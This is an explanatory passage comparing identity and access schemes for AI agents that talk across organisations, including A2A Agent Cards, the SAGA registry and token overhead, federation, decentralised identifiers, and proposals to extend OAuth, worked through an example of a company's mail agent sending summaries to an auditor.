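If the auditor's firm has an agent that receives summaries, the mail agent must be able to find it and communicate with it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now oversees, provides a common format for this. The firm publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists the receiving agent's identity, network address, abilities and authentication requirements. The mail agent's program reads the card, gets the required type of credential from a separate system such as OAuth, and sends the request.

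A malicious agent could publish a card that lists abilities it doesn't have. According to Kalyanasundaram, a recent revision addresses this by adding signatures to cards. A signature lets the company check who vouches for the card and whether anyone has altered it, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle the summary properly. The company still needs its own rules about which outside agents may contact its agent.

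### SAGA's registry and contact rules

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) builds and tests a system that puts such rules in a central registry. Users register their agents with a service called the Provider, and for each agent they set a contact policy and upload a supply of one-time public keys. If the auditor allows 25 keys to any agent from Maya's company but only 15 to her mail agent, the more specific rule applies, so the mail agent can get 15.

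To contact the receiving agent, the mail agent asks the Provider for one key. The Provider checks the policy, subtracts one from the allowance and returns the key with the receiving agent's address. The two agents authenticate each other and combine their keys to create a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues an access token that expires after a set time or number of requests. The agents communicate without the Provider until the mail agent needs another token. With ten requests per token, 15 keys allow at most 150 requests before the auditor must increase the allowance.

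The time this adds depends on how often an agent has to return to the Provider:

added time = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈requests ÷ requests per token⌉

The symbols ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. To make 40 requests, an agent needs four trips if each token allows ten requests, or 40 trips if tokens are single-use. Longer-lasting tokens are faster but give a compromised agent more time before it has to return. With two agents and the Provider on three continents and ten requests per token, Syros and colleagues calculated an overhead of 0.165 seconds per task. This was below 0.6% even for the shortest task, an expense report that took about 28 seconds without SAGA. Of the eight kinds of attack they tested, SAGA blocked seven. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token, and SAGA limited how many requests the attacker could make and for how long.

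SAGA suits long-lived personal agents better than Maya's sub-agents. Only a verified human user can register an agent, and SAGA calls this essential because it prevents agents from registering others without human oversight. If an agent copies itself, the copy has to use its parent's identity and keys. This keeps it within the parent's limits, but 40 unregistered readers would all appear as the coordinator. Maya could register 41 agents herself, but she would have to do so every quarter. The Provider can also see who contacts whom. Organisations with different Providers would need a further protocol to connect them.

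### Federation and decentralised identifiers

Single sign-on between organisations is a form of federation, in which organisations agree in advance to accept each other's statements about identity. Maya's company would need 41 such agreements, one with each of its 40 suppliers and one with the auditor's firm. If agents from all 42 organisations needed to deal with each other directly, the organisations would need 42 × 41 ÷ 2 = 861 agreements. Kalyanasundaram considers federation impractical for large numbers of brief contacts and objects that identity providers can observe every login.

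The alternative is for Maya's company to give the mail agent a signed credential that it can show to anyone. The credential states the agent's permissions, the owner responsible for it and an expiry date. The company publishes its public key under a decentralised identifier, which anyone can look up without a prior agreement. The auditor's firm looks up the key, checks the signature and consults a shared registry to see whether it should accept credentials from Maya's company. Some formats let the agent reveal only part of the credential, such as the company's name and the agent's permission to deliver the summary.

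This replaces many separate agreements with a common list, but somebody still has to decide who belongs on it. Kalyanasundaram also lists quick revocation and custody of the agent's signing keys as open problems. Version 2.0 of the underlying format for signed credentials became a web standard in May 2025, and EU countries must offer their citizens identity wallets that use such credentials. This shows that the technology is mature, but citizens' wallets don't test whether it can issue credentials to 41 programs within a minute.

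### Whether to extend existing standards or replace them

NIST, the OpenID Foundation and the AIMS draft favour building on existing standards. Their best argument is that a new kind of credential is useless to the mail agent until the auditor's portal accepts it, whereas OAuth is already widely used. South warns that if each vendor invented its own agent identity system, developers would have to build a separate integration for each, and every system would bring its own vulnerabilities. Kasselman and colleagues add that many new projects unknowingly repeat existing work.

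Critics can reply that the existing standards are still incomplete. South's own white paper says that OAuth works well within one trust domain but may fall short when agents cross domains, act very independently or work while the user is away. The chaining draft doesn't define how to represent a chain of agents, and the assertion grant doesn't define how to check the acting agent. Extending the standards therefore means writing several more and persuading both organisations to adopt them.

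AEGIS wants a third class of principal alongside people and service accounts. An agent keeps its identity while its purpose changes from task to task, so a fixed role gives it either too much access or too little to be useful. AEGIS would base each decision on three inputs:

decision = f(identity, action, intent)

This addresses a real weakness, because a rule that considers only the agent and the action can't allow the finished summary to be sent to the auditor while blocking reader 7's raw notes. But attribute-based rules can already include the task, and the drafts on missions would attach an approved purpose to OAuth tokens. A separate class of principal also doesn't make stated intent reliable, because a mail agent that states its own purpose can be manipulated into stating a false one.

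SpruceID, which sells credential software, argues that agents should have lasting identities and receive short-lived capabilities as signed credentials. It objects that asking a person to approve every new OAuth connection slows agents down, and that current standards don't fully support portable permissions, delegation chains or offline checks. The objection about approvals is weaker where companies use the assertion grant, which needs no new consent from Maya. The argument for offline checks is stronger, because the auditor's firm could verify an agent even when it couldn't reach the agent's company, although it could then learn of revocations late.

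For Maya's company and its auditor, extending OAuth seems the better choice, because the two organisations already work together and need to set up trust only once. Portable credentials make more sense when organisations have no prior relationship and deal with each other only once. SpruceID itself describes them as a complement to OAuth and SPIFFE, and has asked the NCCoE to compare the two approaches in a demonstration that spans several organisations. The comparison would be more useful if its agents created other agents, since neither the assertion grant nor SAGA handles that case well.
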